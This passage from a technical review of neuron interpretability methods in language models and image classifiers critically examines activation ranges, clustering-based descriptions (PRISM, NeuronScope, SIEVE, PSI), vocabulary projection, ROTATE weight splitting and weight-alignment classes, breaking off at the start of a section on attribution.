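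The classes in these tests were also unusually easy to separate. The interventions were in the second-to-last layer, and BERT and GPT-2 had been fine-tuned to predict these classes. In BERT, 86% of the pairwise overlaps between DBpedia classes were below 25%. Llama had not been fine-tuned to predict its classes, and on a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, 76% of its pairwise overlaps were above 50%. In GPT-2's early layers, the classes overlapped substantially, and distinct bell curves appeared only from about the fifth or sixth layer.

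### Ranges with thousands of concepts

The largest of these datasets has 14 classes. Haider and colleagues also tried finer concepts, such as individual pronouns, brackets and punctuation marks, but again only a few at a time. A full concept profile may cover thousands of concepts, and their ranges all have to fit on the same number line.

Suppose each concept's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and the means lie between 0 and 10. At τ = 2.5 each range is 5 units wide, so only three fit without overlapping. If we spread the means of a thousand concepts evenly over the same interval, neighbouring means are 0.01 apart and the distributions around them overlap by 99.6%. The range for a concept in the middle contains about half of the other concepts' means. Keeping a thousand ranges separate would require means spread over about 5,000 standard deviations, which is implausible for any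 real neuron.

Concepts in a long list also occur together. Each AG-News story belongs to one class, but a sentence can be in English, contain a date, mention a city and be about football. The neuron has only one activation at each token, so that activation would have to lie in the ranges of all four concepts. The ranges must then overlap, and intervening on one concept will affect the others.

MLP neurons pose a further problem because most are inactive on most text, so the great majority of concepts would have nearly the same range, close to zero. A rarely active neuron's distribution is also unlikely to be bell-shaped, since it has a peak near zero and a long tail. Haider and colleagues did find that ranges reduced side effects when applied to SAE features, which are also rarely active, but this was a preliminary test with the 14 DBpedia classes.

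Ranges could still be useful if we combine many neurons. Suppose texts with a concept fall inside the concept's range on 99% of neurons, and other texts do so on 90%. With 100 independent neurons, we would expect about 99 matches for texts with the concept and 90 for other texts, a detectable difference. This would show how a layer represents the concept, but not that any one neuron has a separate function for each concept.

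### Weak and strong activations

La Rosa and colleagues also divide a neuron's activations into ranges, but they choose the ranges first and then look for concepts that fit. They set the ranges with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to the centre of its group. With five groups, each neuron in the last layer of the image classifier ResNet-18 gets five ranges and five formulas of up to three concepts. To save time, the search first estimates the highest IoU that each formula could reach and skips formulas that cannot have the highest IoU for that range. This reduced the number of full IoU calculations per neuron from about 40,000 to 129 and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

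The lowest ranges often had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". When La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, labels of this kind appeared in every range. The search returns these default labels when activations are random, so they are not evidence that the neuron has learned anything. In the trained network, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had default labels, compared with at most 1% of the top three. In a layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, default labels were most common in the middle range, which contains the values near zero.

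Above the default ranges, some neurons became more specific as their activation rose. Neuron 455 responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific settings. Neuron 368 responded to unrelated things, including windmills, closets and amusement parks, in different activation ranges.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. Checking five ranges instead of one could explain the increase. If a neuron had a 31% chance of responding to unrelated concepts in each range, and the ranges were independent, it would have an 84% chance of doing so in at least one. The judgements are also subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge.

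### Clustering the texts that activate a neuron

Two unrelated triggers can produce the same activation, in which case no range will separate them. PRISM, a method that Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sorts the activating texts by their content instead:

1. Record the neuron's average activation on each excerpt from a large collection of web text, and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly through the top 1%.
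2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
3. Use k-means to sort the vectors into five clusters.
4. Show a language model the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster and ask for a description of what they have in common.

PRISM produces five descriptions per neuron. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

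To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score, AUC, is the probability that a text written from the description activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested 60 neurons in each of two models:

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
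|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Five descriptions of other neurons, best | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Five descriptions of other neurons, average | 0.52 | Not reported |

Kopf and colleagues compare PRISM with earlier methods, OpenAI's on GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric on Llama. They emphasise the best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron, which beats both. But five attempts have an advantage over one, since even the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons did as well as OpenAI's single description. A fairer reading is that PRISM usually finds at least one good description for a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and that its descriptions are on average about as good as OpenAI's. In Llama, PRISM's descriptions score close to chance on average, so many of the supposed functions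 are probably not real.

PRISM also measures how polysemantic a neuron is by the average similarity of its five descriptions, where a low similarity indicates unrelated functions. Descriptions of the same Llama neuron were often hardly more alike than descriptions of different neurons. This could mean that Llama's neurons are extremely polysemantic, or that the descriptions are wrong. The measure agreed well with human judgement in a small check, in which one team member rated six examples.

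Clustering by meaning can make a neuron appear to have functions it doesn't have. The top passages for the "stab" and "CAB" neuron that Choi and colleagues studied have unrelated subjects, so a sentence encoder would probably put them into separate clusters. A language model could then describe the neuron as responding to software, law and astronomy, although the letters that activate it appear in all three clusters.

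### Splitting and revising the description

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about a neuron instead of the texts that activate it. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and drafts explanations that include every plausible trigger. It then splits the drafts into separate conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, choosing the number of clusters automatically, and the condition nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a provisional description.

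The next step revises each description in up to five rounds. Each description gets a simulation score on passages that GPT-4o did not use to write it. GPT-4o then receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones, and the best of these is kept.

Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Functions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
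|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Each range covers the averages for the four layers. Revision improved every layer's score by 0.05 to 0.10. Some improvement is expected, because the procedure selects descriptions by the same measure it reports. The main comparison is with NeuronScope's output before revision, so it shows that revision helps but not that splitting a description into parts does. Neurons that are active unusually often may have more triggers than most, so the counts may not hold for a typical neuron.

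The examples suggest that the counts are too high. Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama ended up with six functions, five of which clearly concern ordinary program code. One is the character "#" at the start of a Python comment, and another is the first character of a line that begins a comment, which in Python is often the same "#".

Neuron 12085 in the same layer got three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, event or characteristic, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these are narrower and broader versions of one idea. The method of Choi and colleagues produces a single description, which covers US cities such as Rolla, Corvallis and Auburn, often in connection with a university. This seems more informative than the other three, although its scope would need testing too.

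### Checking each function with new images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. Its method, SIEVE, first discards neurons that respond too evenly to everything, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times their median. For each remaining neuron, SIEVE takes the 20 most activating images, crops them to the region of strongest activation, and clusters the crops. It then uses CLIP to pick the two best concepts for each cluster from a list.

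In the last step, SIEVE tests these concepts by using an image generator to draw new pictures of each one. It records the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. Ji and colleagues call this share the activation rate. For one neuron in ResNet-18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" looked plausible from the top images. Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, so SIEVE kept only the second label.

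On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But SIEVE calculates this figure by averaging the rates of all its labels, discarding every label below that average, and averaging the rest. If four labels had rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, dropping the two below the 60% average would raise it to 85% without improving any label. Without this step, SIEVE's average was 73%, which is a better figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Some of the remaining gain may come from SIEVE's first step, which removes neurons that are hard to describe.

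Discarding bad labels is still valuable, because no label is better than a wrong one. But like other tests that generate inputs from a description, this one accepts labels that are too narrow, such as "Dalmatian" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. The activation rate also can't reveal a function that SIEVE never proposed. Generated images may also differ from those the network was trained on. For a satellite image classifier, the average rate fell to 75% because the generated images looked quite different from real aerial views.

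### Measuring polysemanticity against chance

A clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of images into groups, so we need to know whether the groups are more distinct than chance would produce. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for this, the Polysemanticity Index (PSI). They take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron, convert them to vectors with CLIP, and sort them into two to five clusters. Three numbers then describe the result:

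- **S** measures how well separated the clusters are.
- **Q** measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the original images.
- **D** measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster, as the gap between its best and second-best matching phrases.

Each number has a different scale and can be above zero by luck. Gupta and Kumar therefore recompute it on 20 randomised versions of the data and calculate how many standard deviations the real value lies above their mean. They call this z and convert it to a value between 0 and 1:

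calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A result at chance level has z = 0 and a calibrated score of 0.5. PSI is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a neuron at chance level on all three has a PSI of 0.125. If S is two standard deviations above chance, Q is one above, and D is at chance, the PSI is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.32.

The calibration is only as good as the randomised data. For Q, Gupta and Kumar shuffle the cluster assignments, which is a sensible way to remove any link between clusters and classes. For S, they rotate all the vectors together. S is the silhouette, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

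silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the points. Here are two sets of six points on a line, each divided into two clusters of three:

| Positions | Silhouette |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.51 |
| 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 | 0.87 |

The points in the first row are evenly spaced, with no gap between the clusters, yet the silhouette is well above zero. A good baseline would use points with no real clusters, so that 0.51 counted as chance and 0.87 stood out. Rotation does not provide one because it preserves every distance. The two sets would still score 0.51 and 0.87, so both would look like chance.

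Gupta and Kumar report that S alone perfectly distinguished real neurons from randomised ones in ResNet-50's last block of layers. The procedure they describe should not be able to do this, so their code may differ from it. They report an AUC of 0.987 for the full index in their table but 0.599 in the text. These results need checking before anyone relies on the index.

Even with a better baseline, a high PSI would not necessarily mean that a neuron's functions are unrelated. A neuron that detects dogs might have one cluster of huskies and one of poodles, and these clusters would match the class labels well. D does not reliably detect this problem because it evaluates each cluster separately and does not compare the clusters' names.

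The neuron ranking was also unstable. Rankings based on 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of only 0.42, and D scores from two different text encoders had a correlation of about 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten neurons with a high PSI by replacing the most activating patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation slightly, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real, but a neuron with two triggers should respond strongly to either. The surrounding image may explain the drop, since a patch that activates the neuron in its original setting may not do so elsewhere.

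### How many functions?

The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so a method that relies on it alone can never show that a neuron has just one function. PSI always uses at least two clusters. PRISM always uses five and relies on similar descriptions to show which clusters belong together. If the language model words those descriptions differently enough, one function will look like several.

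If there are too few clusters, such as five for a neuron with eight triggers, PRISM has to merge some triggers, and the description may mention only the most active or most common of them. A small sample can also hide functions. If one trigger accounts for 5% of a neuron's strong activations and SIEVE's 20 images are a random sample of these, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains no example of that trigger and a 38% chance that it contains only one, which is too few to form a recognisable cluster.

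La Rosa and colleagues chose five activation ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the scores. This is a reasonable way to choose the number, and other methods could use it too. Kopf and colleagues left the effect of varying the number of clusters to future work.

A more direct check is to test each description on the texts from the other clusters. If "towns anywhere in the world" predicts the neuron's activations on the "Rolla" texts as well as "Rolla" does, there is no reason to count two functions. If neither description predicts activations on the other's texts, the case for two functions is much stronger. The test should also include texts that don't activate the neuron, because otherwise a description as vague as "English text" could merge all the clusters.

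## Reading a neuron's function from its weights

Clusters of texts and ranges of activation both depend on which texts someone collected. Several methods instead infer a neuron's functions from its weights, which are the same for every input. Most compare the neuron's weight vectors with the vectors the model uses for individual tokens.

### Vocabulary projection

To make a prediction, a transformer takes the dot product of its final residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. These vectors form the output embedding matrix, and the dot products are the logits. Because the stream is a sum, we can calculate each neuron's direct share of a logit. A neuron with activation h adds h × w_out to the stream, which changes the logit of token t by

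h × (w_out · u_t)

where u_t is the token's vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call w_out · u_t the static score, because it doesn't depend on the input. Sorting all tokens by this score gives the neuron's vocabulary projection. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom.

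Suppose that the stream has only two dimensions and that a neuron's output vector is (1, −1):

| Token | Token's vector | Score | Logit change if h = 2 | Logit change if h = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| tea | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| June | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.7 | −1.4 | +0.7 |

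If these were the only tokens and each started at 20%, an activation of 2 would raise "coffee" to 50% and "tea" to 34%, and lower "Monday" and "June" to about 3% each.

A negative activation swaps the promoted and suppressed tokens in the list, which matters for gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B whose lowest-scoring tokens are versions of "when". In their sample of text, its activation ranged from −6.14 to 2.67, so its strongest effect is to promote "when", which the projection lists as suppressed.

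To see how often projections make sense, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of 280 output vectors from two models. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". The students could link 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, and 55% in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For random vectors, the figures were 16% and 23%, and the only patterns found in the Wikipedia model were groups of names. The projections also had some predictive value, as turning up ten chosen vectors reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

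The formula covers only the direct path from a neuron to the output. A neuron in the last layer has no other path, though a final normalisation still rescales the whole stream. A neuron in an early layer also affects every later layer, and these can transform or cancel its output. That output may be useful only to those layers and have little to do with the next token.

Neurons in early layers are sometimes easier to interpret using the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For example, one neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Ireland". When Gerstner and Schütze used the input vectors, "Ireland" was among the top tokens for all three of the neuron's weight vectors. The output vectors gave a less obvious result. Geva and colleagues found recognisable concepts at every depth, but a coherent list of tokens from an early layer doesn't prove that the neuron makes the model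 write them.

### VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, have a language model turn lists of tokens into descriptions. They propose two methods, both of which work for neurons and SAE features:

- **VocabProj** projects the unit's output vector and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
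- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, then runs it again with the unit's activation fixed at a high value. The explainer gets the tokens whose logits rose or fell the most.

TokenChange includes the response of later layers, which VocabProj ignores, but it puts the model in an artificial state.

A unit's triggers and effects can be informative together even when neither is very informative alone. For example, one feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

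The team scored descriptions with two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the unit's peak activation is higher on average for the first five than for the other five. In the output test, the team steers the unit while the model continues a few open prompts such as "I think", then repeats this with two random units. A second language model picks which of the three sets of texts best fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

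The input test is lenient for neurons. If a description is useless, either set of sentences is about equally likely to come out ahead, so roughly half of such descriptions should pass. An SAE feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, in which case the description fails. This table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with SAE features from MLP layers:

| Evidence for the description | Llama neurons, input | Llama SAE, input | Llama SAE, output | GPT-2 SAE, input | GPT-2 SAE, output |
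|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 85.6 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, as raw evidence | 86.2 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, as joined descriptions | 84.9 | 39.1 | 55.5 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Activating text was clearly better for describing what activates a unit. The new methods' advantage on the output test is less consistent. For SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, VocabProj reached 56.5% and activating text 49.2%, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report an advantage for Llama neurons. But in the table, VocabProj is slightly behind on Llama features, and most differences in the output columns are close to the margin of error, about 3 points. VocabProj also did worse on the output test in early layers, as we would expect from a method that uses only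 the direct path.

Giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence at once raised the input score for SAE features by 6 points in Llama and 10 in GPT-2, but made no clear difference for neurons. Transluce's neuron descriptions, each the best of many candidates, scored higher, at 89.8%. For Llama's SAE features, joining three finished descriptions gave the best output score but a much lower input score than using activating text alone (39.1% against 56.4%), so the better way to combine the evidence depends on what the description is for.

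The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, VocabProj gave a more general concept than the activating text, and for another 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear relation.

VocabProj takes little computation. By the paper's estimate, covering every MLP neuron in Gemma-2-2B takes about 1/140 of the computation needed to collect activations on 25,000 short texts. The estimate for TokenChange is lower still, but it seems to leave out the fact that each neuron needs its own run. TokenChange needs about 1,000 tokens for each of 240,000 neurons, or some 245 million in total, while a single pass over the 25,000 texts records every neuron's activations using 3.2 million tokens.

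Weight-based methods can also suggest triggers that a dataset lacks. Some SAE features are called "dead" because they were never active in a large sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on what VocabProj and TokenChange found for such features in Gemma-2-2B. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from MLP layers.

### Why a peaked projection suggests one concept

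The projection of a polysemantic neuron mixes tokens from several concepts, and the top of the list may show only the strongest. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduce ROTATE, a method that tries to find a separate direction for each concept. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

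kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's score in the projection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The fourth power gives outliers a large influence. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero.

Suppose that each concept covers a different 1% of the vocabulary, and that a weight vector gives a score of 1 to the tokens of its concepts and 0 to all others:

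| Concepts in the vector | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 |

Mixing has a similar effect on real scores, which are not simply 0 or 1, because the sum of many unrelated sets of scores tends towards a bell curve. We would therefore expect a vector that combines many concepts to have a low kurtosis. A high kurtosis doesn't guarantee a single concept, since a vector that favoured a random 1% of tokens would also have a kurtosis of 95.

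Avrahamy and colleagues tested the idea on neurons that earlier work had identified as promoting one clear concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This is only weak support for the link, because these neurons originally stood out for the clear patterns in their vocabulary projections. The team also tracked kurtosis as a newer OLMo model trained. It started near zero and rose sharply early on, mostly in the middle and final layers, so it reflects something the model learned.

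### How ROTATE splits a weight vector

ROTATE starts from a weight vector w and looks for a vector v that points in a similar direction but has a more peaked projection. It minimises the loss

L = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where kurtosis(v) is the kurtosis of v's projection and cos(w, v) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term rewards a peaked projection, the rest penalises turning away from w, and λ sets the balance. For example, if λ is 0.3, raising the kurtosis from 3 to 15 lowers the first term by 0.42. That is worth it as long as the cosine stays above 0.58.

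To turn w without changing its length, ROTATE uses a Householder reflection:

v = R w,  R = I − 2 h hᵀ / |h|²

The matrix R reflects w across the plane perpendicular to a vector h. Gradient descent adjusts h instead of a full matrix, and h has only as many entries as w. Suppose w is (0.8, 0.6) and h is (−0.2, 0.6). Then w · h is 0.2 and |h|² is 0.4, so the reflection subtracts h exactly once and gives v = (1, 0). The cosine between w and v is 0.8, which adds 0.2 to the loss. One reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, which explains why adding a second made almost no difference when the team tried it.

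Each round produces one vocabulary channel. Repeating the search would mostly find the same channel again, so ROTATE first masks the tokens that made the projection peaked, defined as those with scores more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. Masked tokens don't count towards the kurtosis, so the next round has to find a different peak. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 78% of the original vector by length with masking and 19% without it. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because these tokens rarely appear in the training data and their unusual vectors can produce a high but meaningless kurtosis.

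The channels are fairly stable. Four runs from different random starting points on 50 neurons produced closely matching sets of channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched channels.

The channels' top tokens also differ from those in the plain projection of the original vector. In a sample of 20 neurons from Gemma-2-2B, a channel's top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in that projection. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens that the plain projection would never reveal. But tokens picked at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the plain projection offers almost no support for the channels' tokens, and evidence for the channels has to come from the neuron's behaviour.

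Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B is an example of a successful split. It activates positively on technical text about negative and positive quantities, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE finds gate channels for "negative" and "until", which match these two kinds of text. The output vector's channels suggest that positive activations promote words like "negative" and "positive", while negative activations promote "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

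### Testing the channels

The main experiment covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of two models, with 50 rounds per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues split the gate vector to study what activates a neuron and the output vector to study its effects. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some activating examples, and two scores measured the result for gate channels:

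- **Faithfulness** is the share of channels whose description predicts the neuron's activation. A language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't, and the channel passes if the first set activates the neuron significantly more.
- **Completeness** measures how much of the neuron's activity the channels cover. For each of 100 texts that strongly activate the neuron, the team finds the channel that best matches the residual stream. A language model then has to pick this channel's description out of five, where the other four come from different neurons.

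No standard method splits single neurons in this way, so the team adapted SAEs as a baseline. For each neuron, they took the 15 features in public residual-stream SAEs that were most similar to the neuron's gate vector. They used either the public descriptions of these features or new ones written the same way as ROTATE's.

| Score and method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
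|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SAE, public descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SAE, new descriptions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| SAE, public descriptions | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

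ROTATE did best in every column, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The completeness comparison also favours ROTATE, because the best match among 50 channels is likely to fit a text better than the best match among 15 features. The SAEs are a rather weak baseline because they were trained to describe the whole residual stream, not single neurons.

Simpler ways of splitting the weights did much worse. One took the top 50 tokens of the plain projection as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. In Gemma, this gave a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 0.04, both below chance. The search for peaked directions evidently finds something that reading further down the token list does not.

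Avrahamy and colleagues then removed single channels from the weights. With v scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

w − (w · v) v

Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. Part of this follows from the arithmetic, because removing channel v lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and the team assigned each input x to the channel with the largest v · x. The test therefore shows that the channels separate the neuron's inputs well, but not that their descriptions are right.

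For output channels, the team put the neuron's output vector into a prompt in place of a token and had the model say what it stood for. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens in the answers by 87–90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14–24% on average, but this varied widely between cases. The answers show which words the model can read out of the vector, but the neuron's effect on ordinary text may be different.

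### Descriptions built from channels

A language model can write short descriptions of neurons that have dozens of channels. For each of 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, a model summarised 25 gate channels and up to 25 input channels in at most 50 words, with separate summaries for positive and negative activations. A second language model read a text that activated the neuron and judged which of two descriptions explained the activation better. It judged each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the two judgments disagreed.

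ROTATE's descriptions beat Transluce's in most comparisons. The margin was largest on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where ROTATE won 63–69% of the time. ROTATE also usually beat descriptions based on both top texts and the plain vocabulary projection, but the two methods nearly tied on the 100 most activating texts. This pattern makes sense because weights aren't skewed towards a neuron's peak activations, as a sample of top texts is.

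However, the judge never saw a text on which the neuron was inactive, so it had no evidence that a description was too broad. Raters who see only a neuron's top images have the same problem. Many of ROTATE's descriptions are very broad. One combines the word "the" with workplace interactions, code overrides, logins, compass directions and possibly female names. For a sentence about a cruise ship's dining room, the judge preferred it to a short description about proper nouns and explanations. ROTATE may have won some comparisons because its descriptions list more possible triggers, and a test that included inactive texts would show how many.

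The method also depends partly on data. Splitting the weights requires no text, but the explainer uses activating examples as well as the token list to describe each channel. A trigger that is missing from the text sample can still have a channel, but its description is based on the token list alone.

The four layers in the main experiment also don't represent the rest. The team chose them because their weights line up well with the vocabulary, and each had a higher completeness than any other layer tested in the same model. In Gemma, completeness was 0.41 in layer 2, 0.44 in layer 8 and 0.37 in layer 24, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 in the main table. In Llama, it was 0.41 in layer 4 and 0.36 in layer 8. All of these scores are above chance, but the low score in layer 24, near the end of Gemma, shows that completeness does not always increase in later layers.

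### Functions that no token expresses

Some neurons do things that no list of tokens can describe. A neuron may respond to a token's position in the text. Others, known as entropy neurons, write to directions that change the length of the residual stream but have almost no effect on the ranking of tokens. The final normalisation rescales the stream, which brings all the logits closer together or pushes them further apart. This makes the model less or more confident without changing its preferred answer. Gerstner and Schütze found two such neurons in OLMo-7B, both in the last layer. A vocabulary projection of these neurons would still produce a list of top tokens, but the list would be misleading.

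### Comparing a neuron's weights with one another

The angles between a neuron's own weight vectors don't depend on the vocabulary at all. Gerstner and Schütze use them to sort gated neurons into six classes, according to how closely the output vector lines up with each of the two vectors that read from the stream. They treat any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as close to zero. The sign of the cosine with w_gate doesn't matter, because flipping both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but reverses that sign. The last column gives the shares among OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons:

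| Class | Cosine of w_out and w_in | Cosine of w_out and w_gate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | 3.5% |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | 0.1% |

An enrichment neuron adds more of a direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional versions, this happens only if the gate also detects something else. For example, a neuron might strengthen "review" as the next word only when the model is predicting a verb. A proportional change neuron detects a direction with its gate and adds or subtracts it, depending on the input vector. An orthogonal output neuron writes something different from what it reads.

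These alignments are far too strong to be accidental, since two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Neurons classed as having orthogonal output often lean towards enrichment too, so the boundary at 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary.

Gerstner and Schütze found similar patterns in all 12 models they studied. Conditional enrichment is the most common form of alignment in the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share is 50%. One possible reason for the pattern is that earlier layers add facts related to what the model has read, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland", and later layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. Nobody has tested this explanation by ablating the neurons. The pattern may be specific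 to gated models, since depletion-like neurons in the older GPT-2 are mostly in earlier layers.

In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles, yet they often detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with a concept that lies along (1, 1). A neuron that reads in both directions has a strongly positive activation only when both readings are positive, which makes it more selective than a neuron that uses one direction twice.

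The classes are most useful when combined with vocabulary projections. One conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "these". Its gate vector points towards "today" and "nowadays", and both its gate and input vectors point away from "these". The neuron apparently promotes "these", as in "these days", when the text is about the present but the model isn't yet predicting that word. Its strongest activation was after a sentence about how social media tools come and go.

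Gerstner and Schütze chose their main examples from late layers because these neurons looked easy to interpret, but the weights could still be misleading. A depletion neuron for "again" should weaken that word whenever the model predicts it. But after the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate product is slightly below zero, so the activation changes sign and the neuron strengthens "again". The weights allow both effects, and only activations on real text show which one occurs.

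## Tracing what a neuron contributes to an output

A neuron's weights show how it can affect the output, and its activations show when it is active, but neither shows how much it contributed to a particular answer. The plain attribution score, activation times gradient, gives a quick estimate of that contribution. It assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, and most refinements are designed to avoid this assumption.

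### Where the gradient misleads

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example in which an input x feeds a neuron with activation h = 2x, and the output is m = min(h, 1), which stops rising once h reaches 1. If x is 1, then h is 2 and m is 1. A small change in h does not change m, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Yet setting h to 0 would lower m from 1 to 0.

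Integrated gradients solve this by looking at more than the end point. They start from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input x. Each part of the input, such as a pixel, gets the score

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂x_i) dα

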